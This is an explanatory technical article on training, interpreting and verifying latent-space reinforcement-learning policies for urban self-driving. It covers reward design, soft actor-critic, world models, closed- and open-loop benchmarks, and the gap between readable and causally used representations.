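# Latent-Space Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving: Training, Interpreting and Verifying the Policy

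## What a latent-space driving policy is and what has to be checked

A latent-space driving policy is a learned controller for a car. One neural network compresses the camera images, the lidar scan (distances measured by laser) and some recent history into a short list of numbers, the latent state. A second network, the policy, takes only that list as input and outputs steering, throttle and braking, or a short planned trajectory. Engineers train the policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The car drives, almost always in a simulator, a formula scores each moment, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards behaviour that scored well.

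The short list makes learning easier. It has also led to the stronger claim that engineers can inspect it to see why the car behaves as it does. In *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka (2020) trained an early agent of this kind for city streets and decoded its latent state into a bird's-eye map of the scene. Such a map is useful, but anyone who has to approve the car also needs to know whether the map explains the driving.

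### One decision at a junction

Suppose the car is approaching a junction at 8 metres per second, about 29 km/h, and its route goes straight ahead. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb just before the crossing. A pedestrian behind the van is walking towards the road, with a head and one leg currently visible past the van's bonnet.

The sizes in what follows come from the agent of Chen and colleagues. The camera delivers an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each. Software draws the lidar points, seen from above, into a second image of the same size and adds the planned route. Together that makes 24,576 numbers, of which the pedestrian accounts for very few. The *encoder* turns them into a latent state of 288 numbers, and it has two further inputs: the previous latent state and the last action. The policy then maps the 288 numbers to a command. In symbols, with $x_t$ for the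 sensor data at time $t$, $z_t$ for the latent state and $a_t$ for the action,

$$z_t = \mathrm{encoder}(z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a \mid z_t).$$

The sign $\sim$ means that the policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over possible actions, and the software draws one action from it. The cycle repeats a tenth of a second later, when the car has moved 80 centimetres.

The formula includes the previous latent state because driving is *partially observable*, which means that the sensor readings at one instant do not fully determine what is on the road. Half a second from now, the van may cover the pedestrian completely, and the frame at that moment will show the van but not the pedestrian. The policy can then brake for the pedestrian only if the latent state still records that someone was walking towards the road, because the policy cannot recover information that the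 encoder has dropped.

Two more networks are used mainly in training. A *decoder* turns the latent state back into an image a person can look at, either the camera image or a *semantic mask*, which is a bird's-eye picture of roads, route, vehicles and the car itself. The correct masks to train on come from *privileged information*, the exact positions that are available in a simulator but not in a real car. A *world model* predicts the next latent state, and usually the next score, from the current latent state and action.

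### Why learning from pixels takes so much driving

The score for one time step is the *reward*, and whoever trains the car writes the formula for it. In the formula of Chen and colleagues the car earns its forward speed in metres per second at every step. It loses 10 for exceeding 8 metres per second and 200 for a collision, with smaller deductions for things like leaving the lane. A crash therefore costs about as much as 25 steps at the permitted speed bring in. The formula has no term for noticing a pedestrian. Training maximises the expected total

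$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, here 0.99, makes later rewards count for a little less.

A policy trained directly on images must learn both what a pedestrian looks like and how to respond to one, using a single reward value per step. The reward often comes late, since a crash may result from a mistake made dozens of steps earlier. The same junction also produces quite different pixels in low sun or rain, and the policy needs experience of many such variants to learn from the reward which differences matter. An encoder and decoder trained to reconstruct their input get much more training signal, because every frame provides 24,576 target values regardless of the reward.

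Chen and colleagues compared their method with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms that had the same encoding networks and a memory, but no decoder and no latent model. They reported that these baselines "almost do not work at all". The tests used one simulated town, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

Most of the field still uses *model-free* methods, which learn from experience without a model of how traffic will respond. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) reviewed around 100 papers in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* and put the model-free share above 80%, but noted that these methods often need large amounts of training data. A policy with a world model can do much of its practising on predicted drives. Zeng and Dong (2026), who survey this approach in *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, say it reduces the experience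 required, but that better accuracy on recorded data does not necessarily make the car safer once it is driving.

### The test settings

That warning depends on the difference between closed-loop and open-loop testing. In *closed-loop* testing, the policy's actions affect what happens next, so if the car brakes late, the next frame shows the pedestrian closer. In *open-loop* testing, the policy runs on a recorded drive, and its outputs don't change the recording. Closed-loop tests reflect real driving more faithfully, but a bad policy can crash the car, so researchers run them mostly in simulation.

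The usual simulator is CARLA, an open-source program built on a video-game engine. It provides streets, weather, traffic and simulated sensors, along with the privileged information used in training.

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop benchmark inside CARLA. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes it as having 220 routes of about 150 metres, five for each of 44 traffic scenarios. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) calls it a "training" benchmark because its towns also appear in the training data of the policies under test. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. The factor for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5, so a car that hits the pedestrian behind the van and then finishes the route without further offences scores 50 out of 100.

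*NAVSIM* (Dauner et al., 2024) tests a policy on recorded real scenes. It queries the policy once, at the start of the scene, and simulates the resulting plan for four seconds while all other road users move as they did in the recording. A collision for which the car is at fault normally sets the score for that scene to zero; otherwise the score averages progress, safety margin and comfort. This is an open-loop test with scoring borrowed from closed-loop tests. A policy that would brake as soon as the pedestrian stepped out from behind the van cannot do so here, because NAVSIM does not query it again.

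*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results and found that NAVSIM, which needs less computation, ranks driving systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The older open-loop measure, distance from the path a human drove, showed no significant relation to closed-loop scores. However, only eight systems had results on both benchmarks, and some ranked differently on the two. SafeDrive, a very cautious system, came third of the eight on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving.

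A good score on these tests is weaker evidence than it seems that the car responds to its sensor data. On older open-loop benchmarks, policies with no camera input reached the best published results by extending the car's past motion. Dauner and colleagues filtered their scenes for this reason, which lowered the score of a car that simply holds its speed and heading from 79% to 22%.

Closed-loop scores can hide the same weakness. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a car that ignored every sensor, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next route point. It scored 48.57 on a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, while UniAD, a well-known camera-based system, scored 53.42. The benchmark's default controller was replacing much of UniAD's steering with its own. When this override was switched off, UniAD's score fell to 19.76.

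### Three things "interpretable" can mean

If scores don't show what the car responds to, the natural next step is to look inside the policy. The word "interpretable" is ambiguous, however, and in the case of the pedestrian behind the van it can mean any of the following.

- *Readable*: someone can recover the fact "there is a pedestrian behind the van" from the latent state.
- *Used*: the policy's braking depends on that fact, so that changing it and nothing else changes the action.
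- *Predictive*: knowing how the policy uses the fact, an engineer can say in advance what the car will do in situations nobody has run.

The usual evidence for readability is a decoded mask or a *probe*, a small, usually linear model trained to predict one named fact from a frozen network's activations. Neither shows that the network uses the information. As Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers*, researchers train the probe separately, after the original model is finished, so its accuracy measures only what information is present.

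In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained language models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to read that property from the resulting models. This result supports the distinction between available information and "causal use", which *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes as well established.

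Training an encoder to reconstruct the scene is another way a driving policy's latent state can come to contain readable facts that the policy does not use. The encoder will tend to retain a pedestrian because the pedestrian is part of the scene, and if the decoder's targets include pedestrians, the encoder is explicitly trained to retain them. This can happen even if the reward does nothing to encourage it.

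The policy might instead have learned to slow down near any large object at the kerb, such as a van. On a test drive past a van and a pedestrian, the mask would show the pedestrian, the probe would detect one, and the car would slow down, as it should. But it would slow down just as much without the pedestrian, and if the van were removed, it would drive on even with the pedestrian in plain view.

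Something like this may happen in real systems. While testing UniAD, Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that it perceives and predicts traffic well, but its planning component makes little use of the results. They suggest this may be why it collapsed when it had to steer for itself. UniAD is not a reinforcement learning policy, and they made the remark in passing and gave no measurements to support it, so it shows little more than that the pattern is plausible.

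Researchers in this area often acknowledge the limit. Chen and colleagues concede that their method gives no intuition about how the agent makes decisions. In *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) write that their index of traffic concepts describes "semantic agreement, not causal relevance".

To show that the policy uses its information about a pedestrian, an engineer has to make an *intervention*, which means changing the pedestrian in the input or in the latent state, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the braking changes as expected. Even if it does, the result comes from particular scenes and may not predict what the policy does in others. Removing the pedestrian from the latent state might weaken the braking at 8 metres per second in daylight but have no effect at dusk, or when the light is green and the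 road beyond is clear. The information may also affect the braking too little to stop the car.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied an open-loop planner trained on recorded drives. They found its internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned features. They edited images to add pedestrians, stop signs or red lights and recorded which features changed, then raised each feature directly and measured the braking. The direction of a feature's response to the image matched the direction of its effect on braking in 61% of cases, with a correlation of 0.17, which corresponds to about 3% of the variation. Some of these features clearly affect braking, but an engineer who predicted the braking from a feature's response to the image would do little better than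 guessing.

It is unsettled, in driving and in other uses of AI, whether looking inside a network will ever support forecasts good enough for safety work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the critical failures that behavioural testing misses.

### The order of work

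To build or evaluate such a car, engineers first train the latent state and the policy together, or train the policy inside a world model. They also have to choose what the latent state keeps, because if the encoder discards information about a pedestrian, no later stage can recover it. They then read the latent state with decoders, probes and sparse autoencoders, and intervene on what they find to test whether the car acts on it.

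Interventions only cover the cases somebody tries. *Formal verification* is an attempt to prove mathematically that the policy has some property for every input in a stated set, for example that it always brakes when the latent state lies in a certain region. Such a proof does not establish that the encoder maps the scene with the half-hidden pedestrian to that region. To catch failures that these checks miss, the car can run a monitor such as a *latent safety filter*, a learned check on the latent state that overrides the policy when it predicts that a failure will soon be unavoidable. Finally, the complete car, including the filter, has to be tested to count how often it fails to stop for the pedestrian.

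## Training the latent state and the driving policy together

Engineers can train the encoder first, freeze it and then train the policy on its output, or they can train both together. Chen and Tomizuka tried a frozen encoder a year before the 2020 agent. Their car repeatedly ran into the back of other cars, which they attributed to the encoding.

### A frozen encoder on a roundabout

Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, replaced raw sensor data with a bird's-eye picture, 40 metres across, of the road, the route, the car and the other vehicles. They drew it using positions that a perception system would supply, and showed movement by drawing each vehicle's recent positions as boxes of fading brightness. They collected 50,000 of these pictures by having a simple controller drive around a roundabout in CARLA, then trained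 a *variational autoencoder* on them. Its encoder compresses each picture into 64 numbers, and its decoder redraws the picture from those numbers. They then froze the encoder and trained policies on the 64 numbers with three reinforcement learning algorithms.

The car had to enter the roundabout in dense traffic and leave at the third exit. Each of the three algorithms made 50 attempts. Soft actor-critic, which the 2020 agent also uses, reached the goal in 58% of its attempts, while DDQN and TD3 never did. Nearly all the failures were rear-end collisions. The fading boxes were the only indication of how fast the vehicle in front was moving, and for some vehicles the fading had nearly disappeared from the decoder's reconstructed images.

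An autoencoder that reconstructs one image at a time can drop the faint trail behind a vehicle's box with little added error. The omission matters more when a model has to predict the next frame, because the trail shows the vehicle's speed, and without it the model will put the vehicle in the wrong place. In *Stochastic Latent Actor-Critic*, Lee, Nagabandi and colleagues (2019) trained such a predictive latent state for simulated robots, using an algorithm they called SLAC. They also tested several other latent models with the same reinforcement learning method, and found that linking successive time steps improved performance more than any other design choice. The 2020 agent closely resembles SLAC applied to driving, with lidar and the semantic mask added.

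### The graphical model

Chen and colleagues describe the agent by a *probabilistic graphical model*, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows that show which quantities depend directly on which. At each time step there are five: the sensor data $x_t$, the mask $m_t$, the latent state $z_t$, the action $a_t$ and a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, explained below. The arrows stand for these probabilities:

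- $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, the *transition model*, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action;
- $p(x_t \mid z_t)$ and $p(m_t \mid z_t)$, the two decoders, which draw the sensor images and the mask;
- $\pi(a_t \mid z_t)$, the policy;
- $p(O_t = 1 \mid z_t, a_t) = \exp(r(z_t, a_t))$, the probability that the action at step $t$ was "optimal", which rises with the reward $r$.

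The unobserved variable $O_t$ makes it possible to express driving well and explaining the sensor data as probabilities, so that one objective can cover both. But $\exp(r)$ is a probability only if the reward is zero or negative, and in ordinary driving this agent's reward is well above zero. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward fixes this and doesn't change which policy is best, as long as all drives have the same number of steps.

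The mask and the action both depend on the latent state, but the diagram has no arrow from the mask to the action because the policy does not take the mask as input. Removing the mask decoder from the finished car would therefore not change how it drives.

### From one objective to two

Take a stored stretch of driving with sensor frames, masks and actions up to the present step $\tau+1$, and consider the next $H$ steps as well. Training should make this quantity large:

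$$\log p(x_{1:\tau+1},\, m_{1:\tau+1},\, O_{\tau+1:\tau+H} = 1 \mid a_{1:\tau}).$$

In words, the model should give high probability to the frames and masks that occurred, and to acting optimally from now on. Computing this probability directly is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible sequence of latent states and future actions. *Variational inference* replaces it with a computable quantity in three steps.

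First, write $D$ for the frames, masks and optimality variables and $u$ for everything unknown, meaning the latent states and the future actions. Choose some distribution $q(u)$ as a guess at the unknowns. Then

$$\log p(D) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{p(D,u)}{q(u)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D,u) - \log q(u)\big].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the *evidence lower bound*. Raising it raises the guaranteed minimum of the quantity that training is meant to increase.

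The second step is to choose the guess $q$. For past steps, $q$ is the encoder, which infers each latent state from the previous one, the last action and the new frame. Future steps have no frames yet, so $q$ uses the transition model to predict the latent states and the policy to pick the actions. Lee and colleagues explain that $q$ has to use the transition model here because otherwise training could raise the bound by making $q$ predict lucky outcomes, such as the pedestrian behind the van stopping at the kerb.

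Third, cancel. The future transition probabilities now appear in both $p$ and $q$, so their logarithms subtract to zero. The remaining terms fall into two groups. The first trains the model:

$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{\tau+1}\big(\log p(x_t|z_t) + \log p(m_t|z_t)\big) - \sum_{t=0}^{\tau} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_{t+1}|z_t,x_{t+1},a_t)\,\|\,p(z_{t+1}|z_t,a_t)\big)\Big]$$

(for $t=0$, where no earlier state exists, the comparison is between $q(z_1|x_1)$ and a fixed starting distribution). The second trains the policy:

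$$\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{t=\tau+1}^{\tau+H}\big(r(z_t,a_t) - \log \pi(a_t|z_t)\big)\Big].$$

Chen and colleagues simplify the encoder by having it estimate each latent state from only the frames up to that moment, although the best estimate of a past state would also use later frames. A car on the road doesn't have later frames when it needs the estimate, so the approximation does little harm.

### What the model terms do to the latent state

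The two logarithms in the first group increase as the reconstructions become more accurate. If a decoder treats pixel errors as Gaussian noise with fixed variance, as SLAC's does, then $\log p(x_t|z_t)$ is the negative squared pixel error, up to constants. The mask term works the same way, but its target comes from the simulator's privileged information.

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they agree. Here it compares the latent state inferred with the new frame to the one predicted without it. When a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly from behind the van, the two differ and the term is large. Training can shrink the term by improving the prediction or by making the encoder ignore unpredictable detail, while the redrawing terms push the encoder to keep whatever helps to draw the scene. A vehicle's speed helps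 with the prediction, so training should favor keeping it in the 2020 latent state. An example on the project page of Chen and colleagues suggests that the latent state does contain speed. After three observed steps, they ran it forward without further sensor data, and the decoded masks still put the surrounding vehicles in the right places.

The latent state has two layers, of 32 and 256 numbers, a structure that Chen and colleagues took from SLAC. In SLAC, only the 32-number layer takes the new frame as input. A network then computes the 256 numbers from those 32, the previous 256 and the last action. The two layers together compress 24,576 sensor values to 288 numbers, about 85 to 1, but all the new information in a frame has to pass through the 32-number layer, a compression of 768 to 1. If the van now hides the pedestrian, any trace of the pedestrian in the larger layer must have come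 through the smaller one in an earlier frame. Training also used sequences of only ten steps, at most four seconds of driving, so it never directly rewarded the agent for remembering something for longer than that.

In SLAC, the model, the critic (the network that estimates future reward) and the policy learn in the same loop from the same stored drives, but the critic and policy losses do not change the encoder. SLAC's model also predicts the reward, so the reward has some influence on the latent state. The 2020 agent has no reward predictor, and its paper doesn't state whether the critic and policy losses change its encoder. If they don't, the reward affects the latent state only by changing where the car goes and so which frames it collects, and nothing in training favors the information that the policy needs.

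### Soft actor-critic

The second group of terms is the objective of *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, and Chen and colleagues optimise it with an algorithm from Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*. The policy should collect reward and also keep its choices spread out:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|z_t))\Big], \qquad \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot|z)) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\log\pi(a|z)].$$

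$\mathcal{H}$ is the *entropy*, which is high when the policy gives many actions similar probabilities. The *temperature* $\alpha$ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. Chen and colleagues' formulas use $\alpha = 1$.

The entropy term rewards randomness, which keeps the policy trying alternatives. If passing a parked van early and passing it late look equally good, the policy keeps doing both until experience shows which is better. The entropy term also makes training more stable. On a simulated humanoid robot, Haarnoja and colleagues found that the full algorithm performed consistently across runs, while results varied widely without the entropy term.

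The algorithm trains two kinds of network. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* $Q(z,a)$ estimates the total future reward, including the entropy bonus, after taking action $a$ in latent state $z$. The algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. The car drives a little further, and the software adds the result to a store of past experience, the *replay buffer*. Old drives remain useful there, whereas many other algorithms need fresh driving for nearly every update.
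2. The software draws a batch from the buffer, and the encoder infers the latent states.
3. The critic moves towards a target made of the reward it just saw plus its own estimate for the next step. Its loss is
$$\tfrac12\Big(Q(z_t,a_t) - \big[r_t + \gamma\,(\bar Q(z_{t+1},a_{t+1}) - \alpha\log\pi(a_{t+1}|z_{t+1}))\big]\Big)^2,$$
where $\bar Q$ is a copy of the critic that changes slowly, so that the target doesn't shift with every update.
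4. The actor shifts probability towards actions that the critic rates highly, by minimising $\alpha\log\pi(a_t|z_t) - Q(z_t,a_t)$.

Step 3 first lowers the value of the last action before a crash. Later passes lower the value of the action before that, and so on back to the moment when braking would have helped. Haarnoja and colleagues also train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate values and the actor then learns to favor the overestimated actions.

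The loss in step 4 is smallest when the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$. If braking has a value of 50 and coasting 48, then at a temperature of 1 the ideal policy brakes $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as often as it coasts. Dividing both values by ten lowers the ratio to $e^{0.2} \approx 1.2$, although braking is still better by the same proportion. Rescaling the reward therefore changes how randomly the car drives. Haarnoja and colleagues found that the reward scale was the only setting they had to tune for each task. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) later replaced the hand-set temperature with one that adjusts itself to hold a chosen average entropy.

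Haarnoja and colleagues proved that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to the best policy in its class. The proof requires finitely many actions, and the exact procedure is feasible only when a table can hold all the values. The proof therefore does not guarantee convergence for neural networks that steer a car.

The later paper also includes a rare measurement of how much a compact state speeds up learning. A real robot hand learned to turn a valve in 20 hours from camera images, and in 3 hours when the algorithm received the valve's position directly.

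### Acting on a single guess

The encoder produces a probability distribution, and the agent draws one sample from it as the latent state. While the van hides the pedestrian, some samples from a good encoder would include a pedestrian and others would not.

In SLAC, Lee and colleagues gave samples of the latent state only to the critic, while the policy reads recent frames and actions. They warn that a policy trained on the samples can become over-optimistic, because training treats each sample as if it were the true state. In their experiments it made no difference which input the policy read, but those experiments used camera images of a lone robot, which leave much less hidden than images of a street.

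The policy in the 2020 agent takes the latent state as input. This makes the agent easier to inspect, since the mask decoder uses the same input. In SLAC, a decoded latent state would not show the policy's input. The drawback of the 2020 design is the risk that Lee and colleagues describe, which Chen and colleagues don't test for.

SLAC's derivation introduces another weakness. Lee and colleagues show that the method values each action as though all uncertainty will disappear after the next step. A policy trained this way can learn to slow down beside the van because a collision is likely, but it gets no credit for slowing down to see more, because the formula assumes the view will be clear a moment later anyway. Lee and colleagues accept this weakness in exchange for a method that is simple and stable to train.

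### The town and the reward

Chen and colleagues trained the agent among 100 other vehicles in one CARLA town, measuring 400 by 400 metres with about 6 km of road. Each episode began with every vehicle in a new random position and lasted at most 500 steps of 0.1 seconds. During training, the agent held each action for four steps to reduce the number of decisions it had to learn from. In evaluation, it chose a new action at every step.

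The full reward is

$$r = 200\,r_{\text{collision}} + v + 10\,r_{\text{fast}} + r_{\text{out}} - 5\delta^2 + 0.2\,r_{\text{lat}} - 0.1.$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second and $\delta$ the steering angle in radians. The terms $r_{\text{collision}}$, $r_{\text{fast}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ are $-1$ when the car collides, exceeds 8 metres per second or leaves its lane, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The term $r_{\text{lat}} = -|\delta|v^2$ penalises sharp steering at speed, and the final constant discourages standing still.

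For a car in a gentle bend at 8 metres per second with a steering angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the speed term adds 8 to the reward. The steering penalty subtracts $5 \times 0.01 = 0.05$, the sideways penalty subtracts $0.2 \times 0.1 \times 64 = 1.28$, and the constant subtracts 0.1. The reward for the step is 6.57, so the penalty for a collision cancels the reward from about 30 such steps, or three seconds of driving.

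The reward creates some odd incentives. A car that would crash within its first 25 steps at full speed earns more by not moving, so a policy that cannot yet steer may learn to stand still. The speeding penalty is a flat 10 per step. On a straight road, a car therefore earns 7.9 per step at 8 metres per second and the same at 18 metres per second (65 km/h), since $18 - 10 - 0.1 = 7.9$. Above 18 metres per second, it earns more than it would at 8. Dense traffic probably prevents the policy from learning to speed, and Chen and colleagues report no such behaviour.

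The 2019 roundabout agent had no such loophole, because its speed term fell as the car went further above the limit of 5 metres per second. But its collision penalty was only 10, equal to the speed term over two steps at that limit. The small penalty and the lost speed information are both possible reasons for its rear-end crashes, and the 2020 agent differed in both.

The reward formula has no term for traffic lights. The other vehicles in the town stop at red, but the learning car's only incentive to do so is that crossing traffic may hit it. Chen and colleagues list pedestrians among the things a mask can show, but describe the town's traffic as vehicles only. In the later paper *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021), which also uses CARLA, the car must avoid pedestrians and obey traffic lights.

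### The driving results

Chen and colleagues compared three versions of the agent with four standard algorithms that have no decoder or latent model: DQN, DDPG, TD3 and soft actor-critic. DQN has a critic but no separate policy, and chooses from a fixed list of actions. DDPG adds a policy network for continuous steering and acceleration. TD3 is a version of DDPG that uses two critics and updates the policy less often. The curves show the average return over five trials, with ten episodes at each evaluation.

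The three versions differ in what the latent state has to explain:

| Version | Input | Decoder targets | Labels from the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors plus mask (the proposed agent) | camera and lidar | camera, lidar and mask | needed in training |
| Sensors only | camera and lidar | camera and lidar | none |
| Mask only | correct mask | mask | needed while driving too |

All three versions, including the sensors-only one, did much better than the four baselines, so the advantage does not depend on the labelled mask. The mask serves to make the latent state readable. The mask-only version is in effect the 2019 agent with a memory, and it assumes a perfect perception system.

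Plain soft actor-critic is the most informative baseline because it uses the same learning algorithm as the proposed agent, but the two differ in more than one way. The baseline's memory has 40 units, while the larger layer of the latent state has 256 numbers. Chen and colleagues also describe no separate tuning for the baselines, although algorithms of this kind are sensitive to their settings. Lee and colleagues included a stronger baseline in their robot tests: DrQ, which is soft actor-critic with random alterations to the training images. It came close to SLAC or matched it without a decoder or a latent model. Chen and colleagues did not test DrQ on the driving task, so part of the gap they found may come from weak baselines.

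The measure is also a problem, because Chen and colleagues report the average discounted return, which is the training reward itself, and give no collision rate or share of completed routes, although the trained agent sometimes hit other vehicles. Under their formula, a car that drove straight at 8 metres per second for a whole 500-step episode would score about 785. One that did the same but crashed after 20 seconds, ending the episode, would score about 657, or 84% as much. A high return shows that the car has learned to move and mostly stay on the road, but a policy that crashes in every episode could still score near the top of the chart.

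During evaluation, the agent sampled its actions from the policy, as it did in training. Haarnoja and colleagues found that always taking the mean action usually scores higher, so the curves may understate what the agent could do. Sampling also means that the same latent state can lead to different steering, which matters to anyone who has to approve the car.

Training and evaluation took place in the same town. The vehicles moved to new positions each time, but the 6 km of road and the buildings beside it stayed the same. Networks of this size could memorise much of this scenery. Chen and colleagues point out that the agent recovers the road layout without a stored map, but without a test in a second town, it is hard to tell whether the encoder works out the layout from the sensor data or recognises the place.

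### Concepts that the designers supplied

Chen and colleagues chose what the semantic mask shows, and the agent learned to draw it from labelled examples, so it did not discover for itself that vehicles are a useful category. If a decoded mask contains a vehicle, the latent state holds enough information to draw one, which the mask term in the objective trained it to hold. The mask has no symbol for a red light, so the agent's decoded masks cannot show whether its latent state records one.

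*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* specifies its concepts more explicitly. Its policy receives a short list of named quantities, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the state of the nearest traffic light, and in one version the simulator provides them directly. Because the policy has no other description of the traffic, it is clear from the start what it can respond to, but it can't react to anything the designers left off the list. The 2020 latent state can hold information that nobody named and that the mask doesn't show.

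Outside a simulator, someone has to produce the labels. The sensors-only version needs no labels, but it has no mask to inspect. For real roads, Chen and colleagues planned to switch to offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on recorded drives instead of in live traffic.

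## Training the policy inside a learned model of traffic

The 2020 agent used its predictions of the next latent state only to shape the encoder, and its policy practised on stored drives. A *Dreamer-type* agent, named after the Dreamer family of algorithms, also practises on drives that its world model generates. This saves a lot of time. *Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) reports that CARLA needs more than 40 seconds to load a route and its traffic scenarios, whereas a neural network can run hundreds of short drives in parallel.

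### One training cycle

A Dreamer-type agent repeats the following steps.

1. The current policy drives in the simulator, and the software stores the sensor data, actions and rewards, and whether the episode ended.
2. The world model trains on stretches of these stored drives.
3. The encoder turns stored frames into latent states, which serve as starting points.
4. From each starting point, the policy picks an action and the world model predicts the next latent state, the reward and whether the drive continues. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*, without any sensor data. Think2Drive uses 15 steps.
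5. The software scores each imagined drive by adding up the predicted rewards and the critic's estimate of everything that would follow.
6. The critic moves towards these scores, and the policy shifts towards the actions that scored well.

The world model is usually a *recurrent state-space model*, which splits the latent state into two parts, $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(z \mid h_t).$$

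The first part, $h_t$, is a memory that the network computes deterministically from the past. The second, $z_t$, is a random sample that represents what the past does not determine, such as whether the pedestrian behind the van steps out. On stored drives, the encoder $q$ uses the new frame to sample $z_t$. Imagined drives have no new frame, so the predictor $p$ samples $z_t$ from the memory alone.

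In DreamerV3, the version that most of the driving systems below build on, $z_t$ consists of 32 variables that each take one of 32 values. Discrete values suit events that either happen or don't. When *Dreamer-SAC* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the discrete variables with Gaussian ones in a highway-driving agent, the agent's average return fell from 371 to 303.

Three losses train the world model:

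$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}} = -\ln p(x_t|s_t) - \ln p(r_t|s_t) - \ln p(c_t|s_t),$$
$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathrm{sg}(q)\,\|\,p)\big), \qquad \mathcal L_{\text{rep}} = \max\big(1,\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p))\big).$$

The first rewards accurate predictions of the sensor data, the reward and the flag $c_t$, which is 1 if the drive continues and 0 if it ends. The 2020 agent had no predictors for the reward or the flag. With these predictors, training also favours a latent state that holds information useful for predicting a crash.

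The other two losses both use the Kullback–Leibler term from the 2020 agent's objective. The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats what is inside the brackets as fixed. $\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}$ therefore improves only the predictor, while $\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$ makes the encoder's output easier to predict. Separate weights let engineers put more emphasis on improving the predictor than on simplifying the encoder's output. The floor of 1 stops both losses from affecting training once the two distributions are close, so the encoder can keep some unpredictable detail.

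### Three imagined steps past the van

Suppose the car is approaching the van at 8 metres per second and each imagined step lasts 0.4 seconds. To keep the arithmetic short, let the reward be the speed in metres per second, minus 200 for a collision, with a discount of 0.99. The world model and critic might then produce these futures:

| Imagined future | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Critic's value afterwards | Return |
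|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on, pedestrian stays | 8 | 8 | 8 | 300 | 314.9 |
| Drives on, pedestrian steps out | 8 | 8 | −192 | none, the drive is over | −172.3 |
| Brakes hard | 5.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 290 | 290.9 |

The first return is $8 + 0.99 \times 8 + 0.99^2 \times 8 + 0.99^3 \times 300$. In the second row, the world model predicts the end of the drive, so the return includes nothing after the third reward.

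Which action is better depends on how often the world model samples the second row, where the pedestrian steps out. If that happens in 10% of the imagined drives, driving on is worth 266.1 on average and braking is worth 290.9. The two are equal at about 4.9%, and below that the best policy for this reward is to drive on.

DreamerV3 updates the policy by minimising

$$-\frac{R_t - v(s_t)}{\max(1, S)}\,\ln \pi(a_t|s_t) \;-\; \beta\,\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s_t)),$$

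where $R_t$ is the imagined return, $v(s_t)$ the critic's estimate before the action and $\mathcal H$ the entropy from the previous section. If the policy currently brakes half the time, $v$ is about 278.5. Braking then beats the estimate by 12.4 and becomes more likely. $S$ is a running average of the spread between high and low returns. Dividing by it keeps the size of the rewards from setting how randomly the car drives, a problem in the original soft actor-critic.

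Full implementations blend several returns, instead of using a single one like those in the table, because the critic and the world model make different errors. One return switches from predicted rewards to the critic's value estimate after one step, another after two steps, and so on.

### From exact positions to cameras

Think2Drive was the first agent of this type to handle CARLA's harder test, Leaderboard 2.0, whose routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long with around 60 traffic scenarios each. It takes privileged input, bird's-eye masks drawn from the simulator's records, and chooses among 30 fixed combinations of steering, throttle and brake. Training took three days on one A6000 graphics processor (GPU). The agent completed 98.6% of the official test routes, with a driving score of 56.8.

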